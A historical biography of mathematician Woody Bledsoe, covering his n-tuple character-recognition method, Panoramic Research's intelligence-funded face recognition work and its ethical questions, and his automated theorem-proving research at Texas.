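# Woody Bledsoe's career in mathematics and artificial intelligence

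## How did a Berkeley mathematician come to teach a computer to read?

Woodrow Wilson "Woody" Bledsoe (1921–1995) was an American mathematician and one of the early researchers in artificial intelligence. He worked first on nuclear weapons, then on programs that recognise letters and faces, and later on programs that prove mathematical theorems. His career in outline:

- 1953: doctorate in mathematics, University of California, Berkeley
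- 1953–60: Sandia Corporation, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico
- 1960–66: Panoramic Research, Inc., a company in Palo Alto, California, which he co-founded
- from 1966: professor of mathematics, University of Texas at Austin
- 1984–87: Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of computer companies in Austin
- 1987–94: University of Texas again

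The fullest accounts of his life are by students and friends: the memorial *In Memoriam Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe* and a 1991 sketch by the Boyers. The memorial draws on that sketch and on notes Bledsoe wrote about himself in 1976. Their praise needs some discounting, but on his years at Sandia they are more reliable than a 2024 article by UT News, the University of Texas's news service, which wrongly dates his arrival at the laboratory to 1960, the year he left. He moved to Albuquerque after his doctorate in 1953, and his best-known paper from the period, published in 1959, lists Sandia as his affiliation.

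### Utah, Berkeley and Sandia

After wartime service as an Army engineer, Bledsoe enrolled at the University of Utah in December 1945 to study electrical engineering. He switched to physics, then to mathematics after a course with Ferdinand Biesele, and received his bachelor's degree in June 1948. He had planned to go on to the California Institute of Technology, but chose Berkeley when it offered him a full fellowship. There he took classes from the logician Alfred Tarski, among others, and earned his doctorate under A. P. Morse.

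The thesis was about measures for topological spaces. A measure assigns a size to sets of points, as length does for pieces of a line, and a topological space is a collection of points with a notion of nearness but not necessarily of distance. This was pure mathematics and didn't involve computers. Bledsoe kept doing some work in the field, publishing with Morse in 1955 and 1963.

Bledsoe turned down teaching offers from Utah, Virginia and Michigan to try atomic research at Sandia. All of Sandia's work was for defence, and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for it. He joined the mathematics department and did systems analysis, which means working out how the parts of a large system affect one another when each part is itself a system. The Boyers' examples are a telephone network and a modern battlefield. Almost all of his research there remains secret, so it is hard to judge its quality or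 know what it taught him. In 1956 he watched a hydrogen bomb test at Eniwetok, in the Marshall Islands.

The exception to the secrecy was his 1959 work with Iben Browning, a Sandia colleague whom the memorial describes as a polymath.

### How the n-tuple method works

In *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, Bledsoe and Browning (1959) explained that they mainly wanted circuits that could make highly reliable decisions even when built from unreliable components. They chose letters and digits as a test case partly because an ordinary printer could handle the output and partly because a working reader would be useful at once.

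Commercial reading machines already existed. Reader's Digest had one by 1955, and the American Bankers Association recommended magnetic ink for cheques in 1956, according to Mary Elizabeth Stevens's 1961 survey for the National Bureau of Standards, *Automatic Character Recognition*. But these machines needed tightly controlled input, such as a special typeface or special ink. Other researchers tried to break each letter into characteristic parts and reassemble it. Bledsoe and Browning wanted a single procedure that could handle any kind of pattern as a whole, without anyone specifying what an A looks like.

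The image falls on a grid of 10 × 15 light sensors, and each of the 150 cells registers dark (1) or light (0). The program first randomly divides the cells into 75 pairs. The pairing ignores the shapes of letters, and the two cells of a pair may be at opposite ends of the grid. The cells in each pair have a fixed order, so a pair has four possible states: 00, 01, 10 or 11.

The program stores what it learns in a table, the memory matrix. The table has a row for each state of each pair, 300 in all, and a column for each of 36 characters, the letters and digits. Every entry starts at zero. To teach the program an A, the operator shows it one. Each of the 75 pairs is then in one state, so the image picks out 75 rows, and the program writes a 1 in the A column of each. A second A of a slightly different shape picks out some of the same rows and some new ones, and the program adds the new 1s.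 It never erases anything, and an entry that is already 1 stays at 1 when its row comes up again.

To read an unknown image, the program uses the same table. It finds the image's 75 rows and counts the 1s in each column across those rows, which gives 36 scores, each between 0 and 75. It then chooses the column with the highest score, breaking ties arbitrarily. If the program has already learned exactly this image as an A, the A column scores 75. Usually it has not, and the score measures how much the new image resembles the old ones.

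A toy example, not taken from Bledsoe and Browning's experiments, shows the arithmetic. Six cells are arranged in three rows of two, numbered row by row, and paired as (1,4), (2,5) and (3,6). The program learns a left bar, with cells 1, 3 and 5 dark, and a top bar, with cells 1 and 2 dark. It then receives a damaged image in which only cells 3 and 5 are dark.

| Pair | Left bar | Top bar | New image |
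|---|---|---|---|
| (1,4) | 10 | 10 | 00 |
| (2,5) | 01 | 10 | 01 |
| (3,6) | 10 | 00 | 10 |

The new image agrees with the left bar on two pairs and with the top bar on none, so the left bar is the better match, even though its top cell is missing from the image.

Bledsoe and Browning attributed the method's success to what they called forbidden states, which can be illustrated with the same six cells. Suppose the program also learns the right bar (cells 2, 4 and 6) and files it with the left bar under "vertical bar". The right bar puts the three pairs into states 01, 10 and 01. Each pair has now recorded both 01 and 10 for this category, but a vertical bar can never produce 00 or 11, because each pair happens to have one cell in each column and the bar darkens exactly one of them. A completely dark grid, with every pair at 11, therefore correctly scores 0 as a vertical bar.

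With single cells instead of pairs, the two bars show each cell dark once and light once. Every possible image, including the all-dark grid and the blank one, therefore gets the maximum score as a vertical bar. Bledsoe and Browning called this saturation.

Pairs are only one choice. An n-tuple is a group of n cells, and n could be anything from 1 to 150. The storage the method needs is

S^n × (N/n) × C = L

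where S is the number of states of one cell (here 2), N the number of cells, C the number of categories and L the number of bits in the memory matrix. For pairs this gives 2² × 75 × 36 = 10,800 bits. Single cells need 2 × 150 × 36, which is also 10,800, so moving from single cells to pairs costs no storage at all. Groups of five need 34,560 bits.

At the largest value, n = 150, the entire grid is one group. The memory cannot saturate, but it needs 36 × 2¹⁵⁰ bits, a 47-digit number. Even with that much memory, the program would recognise only images identical to ones it had already learned. The useful values of n are therefore in between, large enough that a letter's shape rules out some states but small enough that a new image still shares states with the old ones.

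### What the 1959 experiments found

Bledsoe and Browning taught the program with "alphabets", each a full set of the 36 characters. It made no errors on the typed numbers they tried, so they moved on to hand-printed capitals and then to handwritten script.

On hand print, pairs did better than single cells only when the program had several examples to learn from. When it learned five alphabets separately, pairs were if anything slightly worse, averaging 54.01% correct against 56.12% for single cells. When it learned the same five together, single cells fell to 46.42% and pairs rose to 67.63%. This is the best evidence in the paper for the method, because both versions use the same amount of storage and the same teaching material, yet the extra teaching hurts single cells and helps pairs, as the account of saturation predicts.

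A random pairing might simply be lucky, so Bledsoe and Browning reshuffled the cells five times and read the same characters each time. On hand print, the results ranged from 77.2% to 80.1%, with a mean of 78.4%. On handwriting, the results with pairs varied more, from 27% to 35%. They admitted that five shuffles was a small sample, but for print at least, the choice of random pairing does not seem to matter much.

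Handwriting was far harder, even though the script characters were already separated. The program identified 25% of them correctly using pairs of cells and one alphabet, and 50% using groups of five cells and eleven alphabets. Random guessing would get about 3%, so the program had clearly learned something, but it still made too many errors to be useful.

Most of the paper describes attempts to improve this result. The simplest was to move every character to the upper left corner of the grid before learning or reading it, which raised the recognition rate from 50% to 58.56%. Trying each character in a series of slightly shifted positions and keeping the best score gave 60%. These gains are hard to reconcile with the paper's opening claim that the method does not depend significantly on where a pattern lies on the grid. The method depended on position less than single cells did, but position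 still affected its results.

A variation used all 36 scores instead of only the highest. A handwritten *t* tended to score high as a *b* too, while an *a* scored low as a *b*, and such patterns were consistent enough to help identify characters. The program first worked out a typical profile of scores for each character, then compared an unknown character's profile with those. In one test this raised the recognition rate from 32.3% to 45%.

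Bledsoe and Browning then replaced the 36 characters in the memory matrix with ten arbitrary shapes, so that the program described every letter by its resemblance to those shapes. Recognition rose to 51%, and computing time fell. They were plainly pleased that the program could still read a letter correctly after two arbitrary steps, random pairing and then comparison with arbitrary shapes.

The largest gain came from word context. The program counted the letters in an unknown word, added up the letter scores for every word of that length in its vocabulary, and chose the word with the highest total. In one example, using groups of three cells, the program read the *h* of "the" as a *k* and could not distinguish *u* from *e* as the last letter. But *t*, *h* and *e* scored 49, 47 and 50 out of a possible 50 each. Their total of 146 was higher than the totals for a hundred other three-letter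 words, though one word shown in the paper came within two points. Stevens cited this experiment in her survey as a case where the letter chosen may have a lower score than another candidate.

With positioning and context together, the score for handwriting reached 94.32%. Positioning alone had given 58.56%, so nearly 36 points came from using the vocabulary, which contained only 677 common short words. Bledsoe and Browning said that a larger vocabulary would lower the score. Their sample sentence was "The computation is done by the usual machine". With pairs, the program turned "is" into "it" and "usual" into "great"; with groups of five, it got every word right. It can only have read "computation" correctly because the word was on the list, which presumably had few other eleven-letter words.

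Tomasa Santos did the programming and ran the experiments on the computer. Her name appears in the acknowledgements.

### The quarrel over 78.4%

In 1960 Bledsoe and Browning left Sandia to start Panoramic. That year the Bell Labs researchers Highleyman and Kamentsky published a criticism of Bledsoe and Browning's method.

At the time, every laboratory tested its own method on its own samples, so nobody could compare the results. Highleyman and Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, built a scanner that turned handwriting into punched cards, and asked 50 people to write out the 26 letters and ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters. They then ran other people's methods on these cards. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of how AI researchers came to rely on shared tests, reports that the n-tuple method got 19.6% in the Bell Labs test, after Bledsoe and Browning had recorded 78.4% on hand-printed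 characters.

This huge gap need not mean that anyone made a mistake. The 78.4% was the average over the five shuffles, all on one set of characters. Bledsoe and Browning reported the number of alphabets but not the number of writers, whereas the Bell Labs data came from 50 writers. With more varied handwriting, the program records more states for each letter and has fewer forbidden ones. Bledsoe and Browning listed saturation by variable patterns as the first of the method's two main disadvantages (the other was the coarseness of the grid), and it probably explains part of the drop. The 1959 figure was therefore a poor guide to how the program would do with strangers' handwriting, which a reading machine has to handle.

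Bledsoe answered in 1961 by running the method on Highleyman's data. He trained the program on 1,440 characters from 40 writers and tested it on 360 from the other ten. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented case of a "training-test split", now a routine precaution in machine learning. The n-tuple method shows why the precaution is needed. Any image the program has learned gets a perfect score in its own column, so testing on the same images would reveal almost nothing.

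The argument went on through 1961. The *'Highleyman's AI' directory*, an online bibliography, lists Bledsoe's "Further Results", Highleyman's "Further Comments" and a letter by a third researcher, Uhr. In the letter's title, Uhr objects to "A Possibly Misleading Conclusion As to the Inferiority of One Method" to another method that the first is guaranteed to beat.

The guarantee was that groups of cells would be at least as powerful as single cells. A table of pairs contains everything in a table of single cells, and more, because the frequencies of a pair's four states determine how often each cell is dark. The guarantee holds given unlimited examples. With few examples, the program has to fill in a more detailed table from the same evidence and can do worse, as the 54.01% against 56.12% in the 1959 paper had already hinted. Uhr and Vossler fairly wrote in *A Pattern Recognition Program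 that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators* that the method appeared certain to be at least as powerful as single-cell methods, but that this had not yet been demonstrated.

Highleyman's cards remained in use after the quarrel. Other laboratories asked for copies, and in 1963 he offered to mail them to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He warned that the set was incomplete and should serve only as a temporary standard.

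### What became of the method

In 1959, the n-tuple method was limited largely by computer memory. Ullmann (1969), in *Experiments with the n-tuple Method of Pattern Recognition*, simulated it on a larger scale than anyone had reported before and got about 93% of hand-printed numerals right, with no restriction on how people wrote them and no help from word context. The simulation needed about 42 million bits of storage, nearly four thousand times the 10,800 that the original pairs needed. Recognizing ten numerals is also easier than recognizing the full set of 36 characters. Still, the result suggests that Bledsoe and Browning's idea was sound but their computer was too small to demonstrate it.

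Ullmann also found that the plain version, which records only whether a state has ever occurred, did better than a version that weighted the states by likelihood. Bledsoe and Browning had tried something similar to the weighted version, averaging several memory matrices into a table of probabilities. In a few tests on handwriting, this had raised their score from 28% to 52%. The two findings are hard to compare because the data and the amount of memory were so different. One plausible explanation is that weights help when a small table is nearly saturated and matter less when there is room to spare.

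Engineers later built the method into hardware. The best-known machine is WISARD, named after its designers, Wilkie, Stonham and Aleksander. It gives each category its own block of memory, called a discriminator, and uses an incoming image to address all the blocks at once. Researchers have used the same arrangement for speech by laying out a sound as a two-dimensional pattern of dark and light cells and giving each vowel its own discriminator.

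Machines of this family are now called "weightless" neural networks. An ordinary neural network learns by adjusting numerical weights on its connections, usually over many passes through the data. A weightless one learns as the Sandia program did, by writing entries into a table, and needs to see each example only once. By 2020, researchers had published comparisons in which n-tuple classifiers matched or beat other current methods, and experiments that ran them on a quantum computer.

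## What did Panoramic Research do, and who paid for it?

Bledsoe, Browning and a third colleague, Lloyd Lockingen, left Sandia and founded Panoramic Research in Palo Alto in 1960. The company worked on rented computer time. Most of its contracts involved AI and came from the Department of Defense and intelligence agencies, according to *In Memoriam Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe*. Bledsoe recalled in 1976 that he and his colleagues were always trying ideas they hoped would "move the world".

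The other main account of these years is *The Secret History of Facial Recognition*, a 2020 Wired article by Shaun Raviv. It contradicts the memorial about a contract with a magazine and the size of a face recognition experiment.

Panoramic's frequent guests included John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence, as well as the computer scientist Saul Amarel and the Berkeley mathematician Hans Bremermann. Panoramic was certainly an early AI group, and Bledsoe remembered it as one of the first. He mistakenly recalled that it was active before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence", which McCarthy had been using since 1955.

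### The McCall's addresses

McCall's, a women's magazine, printed its subscribers' names and addresses from punched metal plates. By the memorial's account, it hired Panoramic to read the addresses so it could move them to a computer, for a small fee per address, provided the program stayed within a fixed error rate. Bledsoe improved the program until it met the limit on the sample data. It then failed on the real addresses, because McCall's had reused plates from cancelled subscriptions and punched new addresses over old ones. The leftover marks put some of the n-tuple method's groups of cells into states that a clean letter would never produce.

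Raviv reports that Panoramic never won such a contract. The detail about the plates is so specific that it probably comes from someone who worked on the problem. The accounts may differ because payment depended on passing a test with real addresses, which one person could remember as a failed contract and another as no contract at all, but this is a guess.

### Evolution as a search method

Much of Bledsoe's early work at Panoramic aimed to improve the n-tuple method. In 1962 he and his colleague Charles Bisson described this as a problem of optimising the group size, the grouping of cells and the values for the memory matrix. Bisson had some success with gradient search, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that raises the score.

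Bledsoe and Bremermann also tried to imitate evolution. Bremermann had spent several weeks with Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of an early neural network called the perceptron, and both he and Bledsoe were interested in evolving a network's weights. They tested the idea on simpler problems. Their program wrote a candidate solution as a string of 0s and 1s, changed some of the bits at random (mutation), scored the result, kept whichever version was better, and repeated the process.

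A rough calculation shows why this was attractive. Suppose a string has 10,800 bits, like the memory matrix for pairs, half of them are wrong, and each bit affects the score independently. Flipping one random bit at a time and keeping only improvements would correct the whole string in about 100,000 trials on average, while checking every possible string would take 2¹⁰⁸⁰⁰.

But each trial would require rescoring the program on all its sample characters, which took a lot of computing for 1961. Bits can also interact. If two changes help only when made together, the program discards both, because it tests them one at a time and neither helps alone. In papers from 1961 and 1962, Bledsoe analysed how such interactions, mutation and "mating" (combining parts of two strings) affect the speed of the search. Bremermann later recalled that the method worked in principle, but neural networks had so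 many weights that evolving them took an extraordinary amount of computing.

In a 1989 book on genetic algorithms, David Goldberg wrote that Bledsoe's and Bremermann's studies "came closest to the modern notion of a genetic algorithm". Modern genetic algorithms usually keep a population of strings and recombine them. The results Goldberg credited to Bledsoe came from a simpler scheme that generated individuals one at a time, mutated them and saved the better ones.

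Conversations with Bremermann also led Bledsoe to a physical limit on how fast a computer can access its memory. Using Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, he calculated that a computer with a billion bits of memory and a density of 20 grams per cubic centimetre must take more than 10⁻¹⁸ seconds to access that memory. He proposed getting around the limit by spreading many small processors throughout the memory.

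### Ten faces, then failure

On 30 January 1963, Panoramic proposed a study of a "simplified face recognition machine" to the King-Hurley Research Group. The proposal and the follow-up report of March 1964 are now public as *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (Bledsoe, 1963). The study would simplify the problem by using only sharp pictures taken from the same angle. The machine would have to name the person in a picture it had not seen before. Raviv adds that Bledsoe planned to start with ten faces.

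By March 1964 the project had taken on the harder problem of photographs from different angles and in different light. Bledsoe had pursued four approaches:

- better methods for recognising the whole face at once
- recognising separate features and combining the results
- a series of decisions between a few large categories, such as male or female
- processing the pictures beforehand to remove irrelevant variation

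He concluded that machine recognition of a large sample of people was "beyond the state of the art".

Another of his 1964 reports, *The Model Method in Facial Recognition*, shows the difficulty in photographs that Lila Lee-Morrison reproduces in *Portraits of Automated Facial Recognition*. In one, Bledsoe superimposed portraits of two men of different ages, facing the same way in the same light, and the faces merge almost perfectly. In another, he superimposed two pictures of one man, with the head turned differently and the light from another side, and the result is a jumble of ears, eyes and hair. A program that compares pictures point by point would therefore match the two different men and fail to match the one man with himself. This was a serious problem for Bledsoe's earlier n-tuple method, because it also depends on which cells of the grid are dark.

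### The man-machine system

In 1964 and 1965, Bledsoe, Bisson and Helen Chan (later Helen Chan Wolf) had a person locate the facial features in each photograph, which the computer could not do. The operator placed the photograph on a RAND tablet, an early drawing tablet with a stylus, and marked landmarks such as the centres of the pupils, the corners of the eyes and the point of the hairline. The tablet recorded their coordinates. The computer used these to calculate 20 distances, including the width of the mouth and the distance between the pupils, and stored them with the name of the person photographed. To identify a new photograph, it compared the new distances with those in every record and returned the closest matches.

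The team judged the system by how short a list it could return with the right person still on it. If it cut 2,000 records to 20, for example, someone could check those 20 by eye, so the system could be useful without narrowing the list to one name.

The distances are only comparable if both heads face the camera. In a simplified example, each pupil is 3 cm from the centre line of a face, and the tip of the nose is on that line but 4 cm further forward. Seen from the front, the horizontal distance from the nose tip to each pupil is 3 cm. If the head turns by 30 degrees, the pupils appear 2.6 cm on either side of the centre and the nose tip moves 2 cm to one side, so those distances become 0.6 cm and 4.6 cm.

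To undo this, the program needed the angle of the head and the depth of each landmark, but a photograph doesn't show depth. Bledsoe couldn't measure the people in his pictures, so he used a "standard head" based on measurements of seven heads. The program used it to estimate how far each face was turned or tilted, then recalculated the distances as if the face were looking straight ahead.

Real heads differ from the standard one, which makes the method less accurate. In the example, if a man's nose tip is only 3.5 cm in front of his pupils, a program that uses the standard 4 cm will place it about 3 mm off the centre of his face. That error could make similar people harder to tell apart.

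Raviv describes an early trial with 122 photographs, in which the computer matched every set of measurements to the right picture. A larger experiment used about 2,000 images. According to the memorial, operators marked the landmarks on 40 pictures an hour. At that rate, 2,000 pictures took about 50 hours of human work. *About Face* (2021), a survey of how researchers have evaluated face recognition, instead attributes this rate to the slow computers of the time.

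### Did the computer beat people?

After Bledsoe left Panoramic, the work continued at the Stanford Research Institute, mainly under Peter Hart. According to the memorial, the computer consistently beat people at the same recognition tasks in experiments on more than 2,000 photographs. Raviv describes a smaller study that Bledsoe and Hart carried out in 1967 with about 800 photographs, two each of 400 white men. The task was to match the two pictures of the same man. On one test, the fastest person needed six hours and the computer about three minutes.

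The memorial most likely combines two experiments. History of Information's *Woodrow Bledsoe Originates Automated Facial Recognition* lists two relevant technical reports. Panoramic's *Man-Machine Facial Recognition: Report on a Large-Scale Experiment*, from 1966, fits the set of 2,000 images. The Stanford institute issued *Semiautomatic Facial Recognition* in 1968, and the memorial cites it for the comparison with people. The titles and dates don't fully settle the matter, but they fit Raviv's account, and 800 is the better figure for the comparison.

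The three minutes don't include the time a person needed to mark the landmarks before the computer could start. At Panoramic's rate, marking 800 photographs would take 20 hours, so the computer loses most of its advantage in a single round of matching. It regains that advantage when people search the same collection many times, because each photograph needs marking only once, while a human searcher has to look through the photographs again every time.

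Raviv also reports that people did better with turned heads and poor photographs, while the computer did better with ageing. Hart was still enthusiastic in 1996, saying "It really worked!" That seems fair for a system with human help. Fully automatic programs took far longer to approach human accuracy. In 2014 Taigman and colleagues reported that DeepFace, a deep-learning program, was 97.35% accurate at judging whether two photographs showed the same person, compared with about 97.5% for people.

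### Who was behind King-Hurley?

Bledsoe addressed both the 1963 proposal and the 1964 report to King-Hurley. In 1978 Bill Richards of the Washington Post reported that King-Hurley was a shell company through which the CIA bought and sold small aircraft. Christopher Robbins also identified King-Hurley as a front in his 1979 book on the CIA's secret airline. The notes published with Bledsoe's reports cite both Richards and Robbins and list King-Hurley as a front from 1955 to 1969, a period that covers all of Panoramic's face recognition work. Bledsoe's friends separately wrote in the memorial that an unnamed intelligence agency funded the work and allowed little publicity.

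Together, this evidence strongly suggests that the CIA paid, though no CIA document confirms it. Justine Lange, who became interested in the research as a graduate student at New York University, tracked copies of the reports to a University of Texas storage facility in 2012 and 2013. The CIA answered a 2014 Freedom of Information Act request by refusing to confirm or deny that the documents existed. Intelligence agencies often answer this way, so the refusal is weak evidence either way.

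It is also unclear what the CIA wanted from the project or whether it ever used the results. Lee-Morrison writes in *Portraits of Automated Facial Recognition* that the technology seems to have begun under the CIA's research arm. The reports show that they went to an aircraft-trading front, but that is little help in identifying which part of the agency was interested.

The evidence linking Panoramic to MK-Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, is thinner. The artist Trevor Paglen, who rebuilt the standard head as a sculpture for a London exhibition, states in *Bloom* (2020) that the company worked on the agency's experiments with LSD and mind control, but cites no documents. Raviv links the company to two specific MK-Ultra subprojects, one on bacterial and fungal toxins and the other on controlling animals' movements from a distance. Neither description mentions LSD, and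 Paglen treats the MK-Ultra work as separate from the face recognition.

The RAND Corporation may not have been a funder. *FRT in 'Bloom'* (Taylor 2024), a chapter on the history of face recognition, credits RAND funding with bringing Bledsoe's method into police work, but cites no document for that funding. The memorial mentions RAND only in the name of the tablet.

Raviv reports that Bledsoe had some of his files burned in 1995, the year he died, so some of the evidence is lost. Those files may have concerned the CIA, but he did not destroy everything on the subject, because the reports to King-Hurley survived in the university's storage.

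### Whose faces?

The photographs in the 1964 report are all of white men of various ages, and nobody has established where they came from. Lange suspects a criminal database. Taylor writes that Bledsoe's 2,000 images were police mug shots from an "American National Standards Institute Database", which is doubtful because the institute only took that name in 1969. The idea that they were mug shots may come from a misreading of the memorial, which calls the collection "in effect" a book of mug shots to explain how the search worked. *About Face* describes Bledsoe as having an actual book of mug shots and looking for a suspect.

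According to Taylor, New York State recruited Bledsoe to work on its "mug-file problem" for a new computerised system that let criminal-justice agencies share information. The method mainly helped standardise mug shots for computer filing there, and it did not find faces automatically.

An essay excerpted in History News Network's *Facial Surveillance Has Always Been Flawed* compares Bledsoe with Alphonse Bertillon, the Paris police official who introduced the standard mug shot. It argues that both men helped the authorities identify people from their faces without their consent, and that greater accuracy cannot correct this. The essay is right about accuracy, because a better match does nothing for someone who never agreed to be in the collection. But it puts too much weight on the police, since the earliest known client was King-Hurley. Nobody can say whether the men in Bledsoe's photographs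 consented until someone finds out where the pictures came from.

The narrow sample was a technical problem as well as an ethical one. We can't tell much from results on white men about how well the system would have worked on women or people of other backgrounds. The standard head could have made it less accurate for them, since the correction for a turned head gets worse the more a face differs from the seven Bledsoe measured.

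Panoramic also considered having the machine detect race. The 1964 report suggested that a program might narrow its search for an individual by deciding whether a person was male or female, and then whether the person was "Oriental or not". In 1965, Raviv reports, Panoramic proposed to ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, a project to infer people's racial background from their faces. This is harder to defend, because identifying race was now the purpose of the work rather than a step toward identifying an individual. None of the later face recognition reports that History of Information lists has race in its title.

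The evidence about Bledsoe's own attitude is limited. The memorial records that he was proud of the face recognition work and mentions no misgivings. According to the memorial, he published so little of the work because the funder required secrecy.

### Why Bledsoe left

By 1965 Bledsoe thought Panoramic was doing well and could make money. But as its president he had to handle administration and travel to Washington and Albuquerque, which left him less time for "the thing I loved, namely science". He also wanted to return to university life. Lockingen had already moved to the University of Texas in 1963, and Wilson Stone, a geneticist who was vice-chancellor for research there, had been trying to recruit Bledsoe too, for a new group in quantitative genetics. Bledsoe accepted and joined the mathematics department in Austin in January 1966.

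## What did Bledsoe contribute to automated theorem proving at Texas?

In Austin, Bledsoe did some of the genetics work for which Wilson Stone had recruited him. In the early 1970s he and R. H. Richardson, another of Stone's recruits, looked for long stretches of fruit fly chromosomes that recur in slightly different forms. Such copies would support the idea that new species arise by modifying and reusing large groups of genes. A program straightened the chromosomes in microscope images, identified the bands with a geneticist's help, and then searched for matching stretches.

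Most of Bledsoe's research at Texas was on automated theorem proving. The work began in the summer of 1966, on a visit to Sandia, where he and his friend E. J. Gilbert started writing a proof checker for the set theory of A. P. Morse, Bledsoe's former thesis adviser. A proof checker only verifies steps that a person has written down, while a theorem prover must find the steps itself.

Bledsoe and Gilbert noted in a 1967 report that proofs become long and tedious if people use only a minimal set of logical rules. People therefore start taking larger steps, and the steps grow as they move from elementary logic into other mathematics. According to *In Memoriam Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe*, this observation motivated almost all his later work on proof, because he wanted programs to take larger steps too. The memorial's text comes from *Woody Bledsoe*, a 1996 article by Ballantyne, Boyer and Hines.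 All three worked on theorem proving with him, so their account is more reliable on how his methods worked than on how much they mattered.

### How resolution works

Nearly everyone in the field was then using resolution. To prove a statement, a resolution program assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. It first turns the axioms and the negated statement into clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true, so "if P then Q" becomes "not P or Q". When one clause contains P and another contains "not P", the program drops both and joins what remains. For example, "P or Q" and "not P or R" give "Q or R". If the clauses contain variables, the program fills them in to make the two parts match. When nothing remains after a step, the program has found a contradiction.

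Two axioms are enough for an example, if the program can do the arithmetic:

1. 0 is even.
2. x is not even, or x + 2 is even.

To prove that 4 is even, the program adds the clause "4 is not even". The two axioms together give "2 is even". Axiom 2 and the added clause give "2 is not even". These contradict each other, so 4 is even.

Alan Robinson proved that resolution is complete, which means it will eventually prove any statement that follows from the axioms. This holds in the example because a program that keeps combining every possible pair of clauses will eventually reach any given even number. But if the goal is the false statement "5 is even", the program will keep producing even numbers forever.

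It also produces many clauses that the proof doesn't use. Axiom 2 combines with itself to give "x is not even, or x + 4 is even", and later rounds give the same clause with 6 and 8 in place of 4. If the goal is "100 is even", the three starting clauses grow to 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 in five rounds, even without duplicates, and the contradiction only appears in the sixth. With more axioms and longer clauses, there are soon too many clauses for the computer to handle.

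Researchers therefore restricted which clauses a program could combine. In 1965 Larry Wos and colleagues ruled out new clauses that came from the axioms alone. In the example, the program would then have to work backwards from the goal, deriving "98 is not even", "96 is not even", and so on. It would need only 50 new clauses but would reach the contradiction in round 51 instead of round six. According to the memorial, it is a common trade-off for a program to generate fewer clauses per round but need more rounds.

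A restriction can also rule out the only route to a proof, so researchers had to show that each one was still complete. In 1970 Bledsoe and his student Robert Anderson published a new restriction and a general way to prove completeness, called the excess literal method. It involves subtracting the number of clauses from the total number of literals, where a literal is a single statement, or its negation, within a clause. If the result is zero and no clause is empty, every clause has exactly one literal, and a contradictory set must contain a direct clash such as P and "not P".

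If the result is higher, some clause has more than one literal, say "P or Q". Replacing that clause with P gives one simpler problem, and replacing it with Q gives another. Both are still contradictory and have a lower count, so the same argument shows that each has a resolution proof. Joining the two proofs gives a proof for the original problem. To prove a restriction complete, a researcher mainly has to check that the joined proof still obeys it.

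Other students worked on resolution. James Morris built equality into the matching step in 1969. Robert Boyer's 1971 thesis introduced locking, which numbers the literals and lets the program combine clauses only on the lowest-numbered literal in each. Boyer proved that locking is complete using the excess literal method.

### Why Bledsoe "made the switch"

By then Bledsoe was losing faith in resolution. In a 1977 survey he recalled struggling to get a resolution program to prove a fairly simple theorem in set theory. After he added a few rewriting rules and a procedure for splitting goals, the program easily proved this theorem and similar ones. He concluded that the computer had not been doing what a human would do, and counted himself among the researchers who "made the switch" away from resolution.

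*A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) describes this as a move from "machine-oriented" to "human-oriented" proving. It reports that Bledsoe thought methods based purely on the form of statements had reached a plateau. In 1986 he compared using them to putting on blinders to "hunt through a cornfield for a diamond-shaped grain of corn".

Suppose the goal is to prove that A ∩ B, the set of things in both A and B, is the same as B ∩ A. Using the new rules, the program splits this into two goals, that everything in A ∩ B is in B ∩ A and the reverse. It then applies the definition of ∩ to the first goal and gets "if x is in A and in B, then x is in B and in A". This splits into the goals "x is in B" and "x is in A", which are both already among the assumptions. The program never needs to search through other facts about sets.

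Rewriting uses an equation in one direction only. A program could use x + 0 = x to replace x with x + 0, then with x + 0 + 0, and so on, but a mathematician almost always uses it to remove the zero. Wos, Bledsoe and James Slagle were among the first to build such one-way rules into theorem provers.

However, one-way rules can fail to prove equations that follow from the axioms. Three of the usual axioms for a group, a basic structure in algebra, are (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), x + (−x) = 0 and x + 0 = x. They imply that 0 + x = x, but a program that only applies them from left to right can't prove this, because it can't simplify either side. In 1970 Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published a method that tests for such gaps and can often repair them by adding rules. Bledsoe's student Dallas Lankford and Michael Ballantyne later extended this work and built it into resolution and other proof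 procedures.

Bledsoe also let users guide the UT Prover, which he and his students used in various versions for nearly a decade. The program split a problem into subgoals and backtracked when it seemed to be on the wrong path. The user could add a lemma, choose which definition to expand, supply the value of an unknown or abandon a goal. The face recognition system at Panoramic had divided the work between person and program in the same way. This help made the prover more useful to mathematicians, but it makes the results harder to judge, because a well-chosen lemma can supply most of a proof.

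With special rules for inequalities between whole numbers, the prover became the proof engine for a large project to verify computer programs. Ballantyne and Bledsoe also used it to study how mathematicians come up with examples, and it found the smallest finite counterexamples to several conjectures in topology.

### The limit of a sum

The best illustration of Bledsoe's approach is his work on calculus. Bledsoe, Boyer and Henneman (1971), in *Computer Proofs of Limit Theorems*, added four things to an existing prover:

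- types, which record the interval of the real line that a variable belongs to
- a routine for simplifying algebra
- a routine for solving linear inequalities
- a "limit heuristic" designed for this kind of theorem

One theorem in this group states that if f(x) approaches L₁ and g(x) approaches L₂ as x approaches a, then f(x) + g(x) approaches L₁ + L₂. Here, f(x) approaches L₁ if for every positive ε there is a positive δ such that f(x) is within ε of L₁ whenever x is within δ of a but not equal to a. The program therefore has to find a suitable δ for the sum, given only that suitable values exist for f and g separately. Melis (1997) points out in *Progress in Proof Planning* that students find this hard too.

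Melis gives the form of the heuristic. Suppose the program can make some quantity A as small as it likes and needs to show that |B| < ε. It looks for a way to write B as k·A + l, introduces a new number M, and sets itself three easier goals:

|k| < M,  |A| < ε/(2M),  |l| < ε/2

These are enough, because |B| is at most |k|·|A| + |l|, which is then less than M × ε/(2M) + ε/2 = ε.

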